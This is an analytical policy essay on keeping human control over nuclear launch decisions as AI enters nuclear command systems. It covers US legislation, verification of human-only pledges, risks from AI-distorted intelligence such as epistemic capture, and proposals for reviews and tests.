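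A funding ban adds penalties, because a separate law, the Antideficiency Act, applies to American officials who spend money that Congress has withheld. They can lose their jobs, and a knowing violation is a crime. The threat of these penalties could matter years before a nuclear war, when a programme manager signs a contract and an auditor reads it, though it would hardly influence anyone in the last minutes.

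A treaty binds more than one state, but it can be easier for an American president to leave a treaty than for Congress to repeal a statute. Two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, yet presidents have withdrawn from arms control treaties without asking Congress. Treaties can also expire, as New START, the last one limiting American and Russian strategic forces, did in February 2026 without a replacement. Perry World House expects polarised politics in democracies and strongman rule elsewhere to obstruct new treaties, and doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three major nuclear powers. The most durable arrangement would probably combine a statute in each country with a joint statement by those countries. The United States could do this, but the arrangement would do little to constrain a leader who controls the legislature.

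### The operative text of the 2023 bill

Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Ken Buck, a Republican, introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* in the House on 26 April 2023. Senator Ed Markey introduced the Senate version on 1 May with Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders. Most of the text is findings, which explain why Congress should act but have no legal force. Another passage states the “sense of Congress”, meaning its opinion, that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

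Section 4 is the only binding provision. It would bar the government, in any fiscal year, from spending money to “use” an autonomous weapons system without “meaningful human control” for launching a nuclear weapon, or for selecting or engaging the targets of such a launch.

The sponsors took their definition of an autonomous weapons system from Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which describes a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. They fixed the definition as of the bill's enactment, so the Pentagon could not have loosened the ban later by rewriting the directive.

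The bill also defines meaningful human control, a term governments often leave vague. A human must control the selection and engagement of targets, and the time, location and manner of use. A president's approval of a strike would therefore not meet the definition if software chose the targets and the moment of launch.

Section 4 doesn't mention artificial intelligence, so it would cover a launch system that followed a few simple rules, as the Soviet Perimeter system might, as well as one based on machine learning. This is a strength, because the danger of removing people from the decision doesn't depend on how engineers wrote the software. The omission also avoids a dispute over which programs count as AI.

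But the ban applies to spending money to “use” such a system. Although the section's heading refers to deployment, the text doesn't clearly stop the Pentagon from researching, buying or installing one. If officials could lawfully build the system and connect it to the missiles, the ban would apply mainly at the moment of use, when legal penalties would have the least influence. Adding the words “develop, acquire or deploy” would have made it apply earlier.

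The text also requires control by a human but doesn't specify which human. The president's sole authority comes from other rules, so the bill would not have prevented a president from delegating the decision to an officer. A model that only estimated the chance of an attack, or suggested targets to a planner, would fall outside the definition because it couldn't engage a target. The bill would have banned autonomous launches but left most of the likely uses of machine learning in NC3 unrestricted.

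The House leadership sent the House bill to the committees on armed services and foreign affairs, and the Senate version went to the Armed Services Committee. AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* lists 20 Democratic and 5 Republican co-sponsors for the House bill and records no action after its introduction. AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the bill as defunct. Congress did not include a spending ban in Section 1638.

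### The defence act for fiscal 2027

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act, which contains a firmer ban. It would prohibit the use of autonomy and AI for any “decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon”. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the framework to a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which is some evidence that the principle has support in both parties.

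The committee's ban is simpler than the one in the 2023 bill because it prohibits the conduct directly, so a breach wouldn't depend on which budget paid for the system. It covers detonation as well as launch. But the committee left out a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill on 2 June. The 2023 bill had covered targeting only when autonomous weapons did it. Gillibrand's bill could also have covered planning software whose suggestions a human reviews. Without a targeting ban, the committee's version would allow models to help choose targets as long as they don't decide to launch.

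The nuclear ban was part of a draft that otherwise encouraged military AI. The committee urged the Pentagon to “maximize uses” of AI and largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons, subject to human supervision and responsibility. Its members evidently saw no contradiction between adopting AI quickly and reserving this one decision for people. This supports the claim that the rule has few drawbacks, at least in the eyes of legislators who want more military AI.

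A committee draft binds nobody until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. On 22 October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong AI safeguards in the act. The House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. In November Perry World House wrote that governments had found it easy to disavow the idea of a machine launching nuclear weapons but had not yet formally committed to renouncing it. This is a strict standard, since it treats the posture review, Section 1638 and the Biden–Xi statement as less than a formal renunciation.

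### A rule that binds only its author

A posture document binds only the government that wrote it, which is a valid legal objection. If the United States promises to keep a human in the loop, Russia remains free to do otherwise, and the next American president can drop the promise. The commission took this into account when it recommended that Washington make its own affirmation and then seek similar ones from Moscow and Beijing.

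A more interesting version of this objection is that going first weakens a government's bargaining position. *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use of AI?* (The Diplomat, July 2024) explained that the subject had little appeal for China because the United States had already committed itself publicly and so could offer nothing new in return. Beijing might also have felt that Washington was coaxing it into a promise the United States had made on its own.

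Four months later China made that promise anyway, in the Biden–Xi statement. Unofficial talks may have helped. Brookings and Tsinghua University have brought together American and Chinese experts since 2019, and a Brookings event transcript (2025) says the experts had agreed on human control of nuclear launch decisions before the two presidents endorsed it. The two teams had also published a joint glossary of AI terms a few months earlier. The American declarations didn't prevent the Chinese one, though a single case can't show that they caused it.

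The narrow scope of China's promise fits the view that Washington had little left to trade. A government that wants more than the Biden–Xi sentence may therefore need to offer something else. In reply to Sisson's earlier framework, Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, suggested adding a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command, control and communications. Both countries would gain, because each depends on its own command system working in a crisis. Jiang made a similar suggestion in APLN's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, which also recommends that both leaders reaffirm human control.

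Before the two presidents met in 2026, CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, urged the Trump administration to do the same and to move talks on AI in nuclear operations to the working level, where experts could handle the details. An analysis from the John Quincy Adams Society (2025), which favours a restrained foreign policy, describes human control as “a modest but significant entry point” for wider arms control talks. Neither argument depends on the first promise achieving much by itself.

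### A promise that outsiders cannot check

Herbert Lin, a specialist in security and technology at Stanford University, raises a harder objection, which is that outsiders cannot verify what software does inside NC3. He doubts how much a government can learn from another government's promise. Still, the first of five principles in his *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) is that humans remain the most essential element of nuclear command and control.

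Traditional arms control relied on objects that people could count, such as missile silos, which satellites can photograph and inspectors can visit. But a program that waits for human approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and an operator could switch between the two by changing a setting after the inspectors left. To verify the rule, inspectors would need access to the code, the computers that run it and the procedures around them. No nuclear power is likely to allow that, because the same access would help an enemy attack the system.

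Kahl adds that the same AI software can serve civilian and military purposes, and that an observer can hardly tell which military platforms contain AI. He also says that as AI spreads into almost every system, any inspection thorough enough to build confidence might also reveal weaknesses or enable spying. He concludes that verifiable agreements on military AI may be difficult to devise and enforce, but he doesn't think this makes cooperation pointless.

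He and others have proposed partial checks instead. A rival would learn something from each about how a state handles AI, though none would prove that a human must approve a launch.

Jiang wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they can't use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. Sun's reply to Sisson shows why they need a shared definition. Sun writes that nuclear command and control must have a strict human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop design. The 2022 posture review promised a human in the loop, so an American official who spoke of human control in that sense would mean something stricter. Attendees at the FAS meeting likewise noted that the major nuclear states had not agreed on what their statements meant in practice.

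Governments could also exchange information about how they test military AI. Kahl suggests sharing principles and documents that describe the process, but not the code. Perry World House points out that companies developed much of this technology, so some of the relevant testing standards are already public. Negotiators could refer to a published standard more easily than to a classified programme. A state could describe excellent tests and then ignore the results, but a rival would still learn what its engineers were supposed to test for.

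Some limits could apply to equipment that outsiders can see. Jiang recommends that the two governments explore a ban on unmanned platforms that carry nuclear weapons. It is easier to check whether an aircraft has a cockpit than whether its software requires an order before acting. Such a ban would not cover the software in missile command centres, and inspectors might still have to check what weapons an unmanned aircraft carried.

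A government can also look for weaknesses in its own safeguards against unauthorised, mistaken or accidental use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) promotes this practice, which it calls a fail-safe review. NTI (2026) reports that participants in its 2025 workshop on China agreed that such a review needs no negotiation, treaty or verification, and that a state need not share the results. A secret review would do little to reassure a rival, but it could still reveal an approval step that had become a formality.

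Domestic overseers can see far more than foreign ones. The Senate committee's 2026 framework for autonomous weapons would require records of target selection data and logic, tests under realistic conditions and a repository of failures and near misses. An American inspector with the right clearance could compare these records with the law, even if no Chinese inspector saw them. But the Pentagon's proposed budget would cut the office in charge of operational testing by two-thirds, leaving a much smaller staff to do more work.

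### What an unverifiable promise can achieve

The commission accepted in 2021 that nobody could verify joint pledges to require human authorisation, but argued that such pledges could still be stabilising. Whether that is right depends on what each government would gain by secretly breaking its pledge.

Suppose a government gives a value of 3 to a world in which both sides keep humans in charge of nuclear use, 2 to one in which only it automates the decision, 1 to one in which both automate, and 0 to one in which only its rival does. These numbers are invented, and only their order and spacing affect the result. If *q* is the probability that the rival keeps humans in charge, human control is worth 3*q* on average, and automating is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* + 1. The government therefore does better with human control whenever *q* is above one half. A promise that raised its estimate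 of *q* from 0.4 to 0.6 would change its decision, even if no inspections verified the promise.

Suppose instead that automating alone is worth 4 because it brings a military advantage. Human control is still worth 3*q*, but automating is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*), or 3*q* + 1, which is higher whatever the rival does. No promise could then make restraint worthwhile, and a government would be foolish to rely on an unverified one. Much of the dispute between Lin and the supporters of a rule is therefore about whether automating the decision would bring a real advantage. Supporters think the advantage would be small, since a machine could start a war by mistake and would take power away from the leader who installed it.

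Even in the first case, a government that planned to automate would want its rival to hold back, because it would then get 2 instead of 1. It therefore has a reason to make a false promise, and a careful rival should not change its estimate much on words alone. Partial checks make a false promise harder to keep up, because a state that has passed a law, exchanged testing documents and trained its officers to expect an approval step would have to deceive many of its own people as well as its rival.

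In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) offers a more modest standard for judging such measures. She treats the recent US–China steps on AI as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding arrangements to reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate. They have no means of enforcement or verification, so she doesn't regard them as arms control. They are meant to lower the risk that one side mistakes an accident or an ambiguous action for an attack. By this standard, a human-only promise succeeds if it gives officials an agreed starting point for asking questions, even if they don't fully believe each other's answers.

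Someone would have to answer those questions quickly, because a missile would arrive in about half an hour. Jiang proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, through which one government could tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to create a channel for such incidents. But the China scholar Carla Freeman, cited by Baptista and Chen, doubts the value of the existing military hotline because Chinese officials refused American calls after a suspected spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She expects Chinese officials to wait until their top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days.

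## The view that a rule about the final decision is too narrow

A government could follow a human-only rule exactly and still use nuclear weapons because of a software error. The president would decide and officers would carry out the order, but the decision would be based on a false belief. Some supporters of the rule argue that it is not enough to deal with this danger. They include the Arms Control Association, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

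In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) said in Washington on 11 September that the most consequential risks may come from something other than giving machines launch authority. He pointed to AI that changes the information around a decision, speeds decisions up, shapes what commanders believe and increasingly takes actions on people's behalf. In his 2025 article, he had called automating launch authority well understood and relatively easy to prohibit.

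Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, similarly calls the human-in-the-loop principle “necessary” but “clearly insufficient” to prevent every kind of accident that AI could cause (*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). Slovic and Lin warn that current systems could amplify people's blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information (*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, 2026).

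Military commands already use AI for this kind of work. Kimball quotes March 2026 testimony by Correll, the STRATCOM commander, that AI and machine learning were “now integral” to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast data streams. The testimony does not show that a model's output reaches the president.

### From a misread image to a strike option

Suppose the United States is several days into a conventional war with a nuclear-armed rival. The rival moves some mobile missile launchers out of their base to protect them from air attack. An American computer vision model, built to find conventional targets, labels the movement as preparation to fire and marks that label uncertain. Shanahan cites the vision models of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies AI to intelligence, as an example of a seemingly unrelated tool that could affect nuclear decisions.

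An analyst with hundreds of reports to read uses a language model to summarize them. The summary includes a claim that missile units are moving to firing positions but leaves out the uncertainty. A second agency repeats the claim, so the officer preparing the president's briefing sees two reports that agree. Planning software, with the claim entered as fact, then ranks an early strike on the launchers above waiting. The president can choose a limited nuclear strike, a conventional strike that might miss some launchers, or a delay that now looks reckless, and nobody suggests checking the original image again.

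If a repeated report leads officials to count one ambiguous image twice, an unlikely attack can seem probable. In an invented example, officials start out thinking there is a 5% chance that the rival is preparing to fire, which is odds of 1 to 19. If such an image is six times as likely when a launch is coming as when it isn't, the odds should rise to 6 to 19, or 24%. If officials count the image twice, they multiply by six again and get 36 to 19, or about 65%. The practice of checking missile warnings against two kinds of sensor would not prevent this error, because no missile has been launched.

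The president's choice in this example would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement and Section 1638. The choice might also satisfy the US–UK–French wording on “informing and executing” decisions, because an analyst, a briefing officer and a planner all took part. But none of them caught the error, because they didn't know there was anything to check.

Shanahan calls this a cascading effect, in which a small error passes through connected systems and has disproportionate consequences. An enemy could also start one on purpose, for example with a faked recording of a leader or disinformation designed to distort warning indicators. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, points out that detecting a launch is easier than deciding whether it is a threat, because that judgment requires political and military context that a model may lack. Kimball also fears that commanders under pressure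 will choose from options generated by algorithms and neglect more creative solutions.

A real incident in 2026 resembled the first part of the example. During the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship that it believed was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, describes a CNN investigation that traced this belief to an “entirely false” report by an analyst who had used AI. Military aircraft were already in the air when the error was discovered, and one of CNN's sources thought the incident had almost started a war. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology world was too busy with imaginary doomsday scenarios to pay attention to the incident.

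Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who studies wargames at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left the uncertainty out of their briefings. She said AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment and much harder to see where the data came from. Keating calls the incident a textbook case of automation bias, but he notes that CNN did not establish how the analyst had used AI, so this diagnosis goes further than the evidence. The incident does show that a false report made with AI can set forces in motion, and that someone can still catch the mistake in time, at least when no missile is in flight.

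### Epistemic capture

In his 2026 remarks, Shanahan distinguishes automation bias, which he describes as “humans placing undue confidence in machine outputs”, from “epistemic capture” (epistemic means relating to knowledge). He says that frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, increase automation bias and also introduce epistemic capture, which he calls “more insidious and potentially more dangerous”. His main warning in the speech is that AI may shape “what commanders believe to be true”.

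Shanahan's 2025 article helps explain why his concern is broader than automation bias. People who trust a machine too much still know they are relying on one, but he also worries about leaders who don't know that AI has influenced their view of a crisis. An officer can learn to question a label on a screen, but that training does little to help a president reading a paragraph that a model drafted and an official signed.

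The same difference makes the larger risk harder to study. Researchers can measure automation bias by planting errors in a machine's output and counting how many people notice them. It is much less clear how they would measure the influence of many systems on a belief that a leader formed over several days. Shanahan warns of a plausible failure, but nobody can yet say how likely it is.

### Limits on particular uses

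The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Kimball suggests that software that assists early warning should have no physical connection to launch authority. Governments should also build "firebreaks" into their command systems to automatically block any step towards nuclear use or escalation that a human has not approved. They should not use AI-assisted software to select targets for nuclear war plans, or to choose new ones after a nuclear war has begun.

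The first two safeguards would make the human-only rule harder to break, because a machine with no connection to the launch system cannot launch anything. But they would not have helped in the mobile launcher example. The president approved the strike, so a firebreak would not have stopped it. The ban on target selection would have made more difference, since human planners would have had to draw up the options themselves. They might have asked how anyone knew that the launchers were about to fire, or accepted the briefing and chosen the same targets.

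Shanahan is less ready than Kimball to name prohibitions in advance. He wants senior military and intelligence leaders to begin detailed studies now, using red teams (groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses). They would then prohibit particular uses if the studies show that the combined effects are too dangerous. He sees clear value and little risk in using AI for warhead design and weapon safety. His approach is less likely than Kimball's to ban something useful by mistake, but it would take effect later.

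### Rules for the conventional systems

A rule limited to NC3 would not cover the vision model in the example, which belongs to the conventional forces. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) treats AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons as a separate risk area, alongside NC3 and the nuclear balance. Kimball adds that the Pentagon plans to integrate its conventional and nuclear command systems. An enemy's cyberattack on the conventional systems could then look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal.

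Shanahan wants the armed forces to map how AI in these systems could influence nuclear decisions, from the most likely effects to the most dangerous, and to share the results with senior leaders. At a minimum, he would require explicit disclosure whenever anyone uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options.

Disclosure would have put a warning on the analyst's summary. But if a command uses AI in most of its analysis, most of its reports will carry the same warning and readers will learn to ignore it. A better disclosure would attach the model's stated uncertainty and the original image to the claim, so that a briefing officer could see that both reports came from one source. Even then, Shanahan accepts that a real crisis may leave no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence.

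Governments and companies can improve conventional systems without any nuclear agreement. On the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating attributes the strike to probably outdated data in Maven, Palantir's targeting system. Palantir responded with upgrades meant to make Maven re-examine the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. The same check could help with nuclear decisions, although Palantir added it only after the strike.

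### Reviews and tests

Fail-safe reviews let a government find weaknesses in its own nuclear safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic. It argues that AI undermines assumptions that guided earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it.

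The organisation also says that the people who build frontier models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI. A review team would need both kinds of expert, as well as access to the intelligence systems that supply nuclear commands. It would also have to repeat its review often, because findings about last year's model may hardly apply to its replacement.

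The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes a more specific set of tests. STRATCOM would write the framework with two Pentagon policy offices, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it. Oversight would be strictest where a failure could directly affect escalation or deterrence, so a model that predicts how warheads age would face less scrutiny than one used in early warning.

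The framework would cover three kinds of failure:

- **False output:** Testers would measure how often a model makes things up under a wide range of realistic conditions. They would need data like those the model will meet in use, which may be highly sensitive.
- **Poor human checks:** Operators would use the system in conditions close to real service, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure.
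- **Attack:** Red teams would try known methods of corrupting or hijacking the model and record how both the system and its operators respond.

A test of this kind could reproduce the example if exercise staff planted a misread image and checked whether the president's briefing still mentioned the uncertainty. Shanahan says, though, that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis, and that exercises are crucial but not sufficient. The proposal would also bring DARPA and the digital office into the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves requirements for the American arsenal, so that people who understand AI would take part in decisions about what to build.

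### More time to decide

An agreed minimum decision time would ease the pressure to decide quickly, which makes people rely on software. Kimball comes close to proposing this when he asks nuclear-armed states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation, but he doesn't specify a number of minutes. No agreement can slow down a missile, so guaranteeing a minimum would require a government to give up launching before enemy warheads land. The president is already allowed to wait, but a firm policy of waiting would remove the deadline set by the warheads' arrival.

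This would reduce the danger from any false warning, whether or not AI caused it. It would also be the hardest measure to persuade governments to accept, because a government that adopted it would risk losing its land-based missiles in their silos. And it would not have solved the problem in the example, where the rival had launched nothing and the urgency came from the error. Kimball's other request, an agreement that nuclear weapons exist solely to deter nuclear attack, would be more relevant to that case, since it would make a first strike harder to justify.

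### Whether anyone could define and check a broader rule

Russia objects that international law does not define “meaningful human control”. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia raises the same objection to “context-appropriate human control and judgement” and to “predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability”. Negotiators would need words like these to regulate a tool that summarises intelligence, so the objection is more damaging to a broad rule than to a narrow one. India has also said that states lack a shared understanding of the concepts.

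The Nuclear Threat Initiative concedes part of the point, saying it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders relied on AI assessments, or if AI had sped up events so much that people needed it to keep up. The organisation treats this as a reason to look beyond human control, but a sceptical government could equally treat it as a reason not to sign anything. A definition of meaningful human control would also have to satisfy more parties than in the past. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* observes that the old framework of deterrence between Washington and Moscow no longer fits a world with three major nuclear powers.

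One reply is that negotiators can avoid the disputed phrase. "No AI may select nuclear targets" is nearly as clear as "only a human may authorise nuclear use", although negotiators would still have to agree on which software counts as AI. Russia's own statement described several means of exercising human control, so talks could begin with those. This approach works well for bans on particular uses, but less well for the influence of many small tools on a leader's beliefs, which no single ban would cover.

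AI's influence on a decision is also hard to measure. Investigators could establish whether a president gave an order, but they have no unit for how much AI shaped the president's thinking. The Federation of American Scientists' framework would partly solve this by measuring the parts of that influence separately. For example, a government could refuse to adopt a summary tool if tired analysts missed more than one in a hundred planted errors. The result would apply only to the conditions tested, but it would be more informative than a promise that a human is in the loop.

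Foreign inspectors would find a broad rule even harder to check than a narrow one, because they would have to examine a rival's intelligence software as well as its launch systems. Most of these proposals avoid the problem by relying on governments to examine themselves. Kimball thinks this is not enough because national policies are too easy to change. He wants legislation and international agreements, with regular reports to a standing group of government experts. Shanahan doubts that states will soon conclude a formal agreement even on the narrow rule. Perry World House is more hopeful and suggests that cooperation may have greater potential where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than elsewhere in either field.

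The two kinds of rule can be in separate documents. Governments could limit their agreements with each other to the short promise about authorisation, and use reviews, tests and disclosure rules at home. That would protect the narrow rule from disputes over definitions, but each government would judge its own systems, often in secret.

A broad rule could also prohibit useful tools. The New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a president with only a few minutes might choose more carefully if software could estimate the military effects and civilian harm of different options. Kimball's limits on targeting could rule out such a tool, even if the tool led the president to order a smaller strike or none.

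## The view that machine learning can strengthen human control

Some specialists and military officers accept a human-only rule, or at least see no harm in it, but don't want it used as a reason to keep AI out of NC3. They think machine learning could give leaders better information and make the weapons harder to misuse. Herbert Lin makes this case in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. He describes machine learning as another way of programming a computer, so it could in principle be used anywhere the nuclear forces already use computers. Staff officers almost certainly write reports with autocomplete, and nobody objects. At the other extreme, Lin calls it absurd to let AI decide on a launch, and says nobody has seriously proposed it. He is interested in the many uses between these extremes.

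Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) took a similar position earlier in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*. They thought machine learning was too immature to handle nuclear tasks without human control, but they expected automation to reduce accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis. They mostly meant older software that follows written rules, and they called many of the benefits speculative, so their paper is only indirect evidence about what learned models can do.

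### Strategic Command's position

STRATCOM wants faster decisions that are still made by humans. General Cotton, then its commander, said in October 2024 that advanced AI and data analytics “provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture”. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*, he also wanted “a human decision in the loop” so that the command could adopt such tools as widely as possible. Read literally, this makes human control a way to adopt more AI, whereas most supporters of a human-only rule see it as a limit on AI.

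His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told an intelligence conference in Tampa in August 2026 that AI would improve key decisions but would not replace the people making them. He said it could flag signs of change long before an analyst would, as GovCIO Media reports, which would leave more time to warn leaders. “Key decisions” could mean only the president's choice, or also the warning teams' judgement that an attack is under way. At his command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, Correll said the Pentagon was modernising NC3, integrating AI, and renewing its missiles, submarines and bombers at the same time, according to Salem, in *STRATCOM*.

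### How the benefits would work

Faster warning is the most obvious benefit. In Blair's sequence for a Russian attack, the warning teams report their confidence about three minutes after the first satellite detection. A model could compare sensor readings faster than people can, though it cannot detect a missile before liftoff. If it cut those three minutes to one and officers briefed the president two minutes earlier, the president would have about nine minutes to deliberate instead of seven.

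Automation can also reduce the time needed to carry out a decision, which lets a president decide later. Horowitz and colleagues give an example from the end of the Cold War, when the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. Computers could reportedly restore the wartime targets in ten seconds, which probably made leaders more comfortable with this precaution. But Russian missiles reportedly return to their wartime targets automatically if launched without a flight plan, so the precaution might not help in an accidental launch.

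Better software could also reject false signals. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a machine learning program for the US Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it was likely to be a missile. According to Agahi, software could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, and look for unusual readings that suggest a faulty sensor.

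These methods would be much less useful against convincing false data. In November 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, causing a false alarm. Lin thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic tape contains every signal an attack would produce. To recognise the mistake, someone had to look beyond the sensor data.

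The wording on a warning screen also matters. In 1983 a Soviet warning system displayed "launch" and "missile strike" to the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, who correctly decided that it was malfunctioning. Horowitz and colleagues point out that the system had actually measured a flash. Displaying "flash" would have reported only the measurement and made it easier to doubt that there was an attack, although Petrov would have needed an extra step to interpret it.

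Machine learning can help defend NC3 computers. Older security software looks for the signatures of known malicious programs, while a model that has learned a network's normal activity can flag a new kind of intrusion. Cybersecurity was the only use of AI inside NC3 that Scharre and Depp could identify in 2026. A false alarm usually takes up some of an analyst's time, but it could do much more harm if the software were free to disconnect suspicious equipment by itself during a crisis.

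Horowitz and colleagues suggest using uncrewed aircraft that stay aloft for long periods to relay messages if an enemy disables the satellites. Networks could also repair themselves by routing messages around jammed or destroyed equipment. More resilient communications might do more for human control than faster warning would, because a president who trusts them to survive has less reason to order a launch early for fear of losing contact with the forces.

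Finally, Lin argues that AI could tighten control over who gets near the weapons. The Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons and their command systems, and can disqualify them for problems such as drug misuse, debt or security violations. A model could screen the large volume of incoming information and flag items for a person to review. Another could help confirm someone's identity at an entrance, for example from the way they walk. A prediction that an officer will become unreliable is harder to check than identity, because an officer who loses the job has no chance to prove it wrong.

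### Lin's criteria for lower-risk uses

Lin does not think all these uses are equally safe. He proposes six conditions, each of which makes a use of AI in the nuclear forces less risky:

1. The stakes are low and mistakes do little harm, so the military can gain experience safely.
2. Companies are pursuing the same or a similar application, which gives the military experience and measures of success to build on, although its own needs may differ.
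3. People have enough time to review the output. They can do this when AI helps choose targets in advance, but not when it chooses them in real time.
4. People can compare the output with a clear ground truth, meaning facts that establish whether it was right. Judgements about an enemy's intent do badly on this test.
5. Operators can separate the AI from the rest of the system and keep working competently if it fails.
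6. Independent safeguards can detect a failure and prevent its worst consequences.

Two possible uses, predicting equipment failures in a communications network and classifying a possible missile launch, come out very differently.

| Condition | Predicting equipment failures | Classifying a possible launch |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Mostly. An error wastes a part or leaves a link out of service | No. An error could contribute to a nuclear war |
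| Commercial equivalent | Yes. Telephone companies face the same problem | Only in part. Companies classify images, but not nuclear attacks |
| Time to review | Usually days or weeks | About three minutes before the first report |
| Ground truth | Usually. The part fails or keeps working | Only in part. Test launches show what a missile looks like, but nobody has data from a real nuclear attack |
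| Separable | Yes. Technicians can return to a fixed replacement schedule | Only if crews keep the original data and practise without the model |
| Safeguards | Spare links and repair crews | Radar may expose the error, but nobody can recall a launched missile |

Better engineering could narrow some of these differences. A command could keep its old displays and train crews to use them, which would make the launch classifier easier to separate. But even a much more accurate classifier would not slow the missile or make a mistake less harmful, so the differences in time and stakes would remain.

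The maintenance tool also carries risks. If technicians replace every part the model flags, they never learn which ones would have kept working, so they need to test some of the parts they remove. Errors in the model could also lead them to take several links out of service at once. The command could prevent this by limiting how many links are under repair at the same time.

The US Air Force is already looking for a tool of this lower-risk kind. In August 2026 it was seeking a single AI interface for Minuteman III maintenance data held in dozens of separate systems, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles*. If the tool misreads a repair record, a technician can usually inspect the missile.

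Lin says the six conditions measure different things and have no common scale. He advises policymakers to consider them together, and thinks an application makes more sense the more of them it meets. But counting them would be misleading, because a launch classifier with a commercial equivalent, a clean off switch and a second sensor as backup would meet half the conditions, and its errors could still be catastrophic. It would be safer to demand more of the other conditions as the stakes rise.

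### The same software in different nuclear forces

Lin also argues that the risk of AI in nuclear command depends on a state's nuclear posture, which includes its forces, command arrangements, doctrine and priorities. Suppose two countries buy the same launch classifier and get the same false alarm. One country has missiles in silos and plans to launch them before incoming warheads land, so the error could start a nuclear war. The other keeps its weapons on submarines and retaliates only after nuclear explosions on its territory. Its leaders might put their forces on alert, which could frighten a rival, but they would not launch unless an explosion occurred.

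A government can therefore make the same software less dangerous by changing its nuclear forces. Lin's example is giving up silo-based missiles, which would remove the need to launch on warning. He takes no position on whether the United States should give them up.

A state's posture also affects how sensitive it wants its warning system to be. Let *p* be the probability of a real attack, *F* the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from missing an attack. Raising the alarm is better on average when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If missing an attack is nine times as harmful, the threshold drops to 10%, and the state will accept many more false alarms.

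Horowitz and colleagues make a similar argument without using a formula. A state that fears losing its whole arsenal in a first strike has more reason to take risks with automation than a state confident its weapons would survive, because the first would lose more by missing a warning. They contrast American officials, who worried most about false alarms, with Chinese officials, who worried most about missing an attack and were investing in AI partly for that reason.

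### What happens to the saved minutes

The argument that better warning gives leaders more time depends on their using that time to think. In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025) thinks AI could give American leaders more time, since launching on warning may leave them less than 20 minutes. But he warns that states may rush to automate and respond faster, which would shorten the time to decide.

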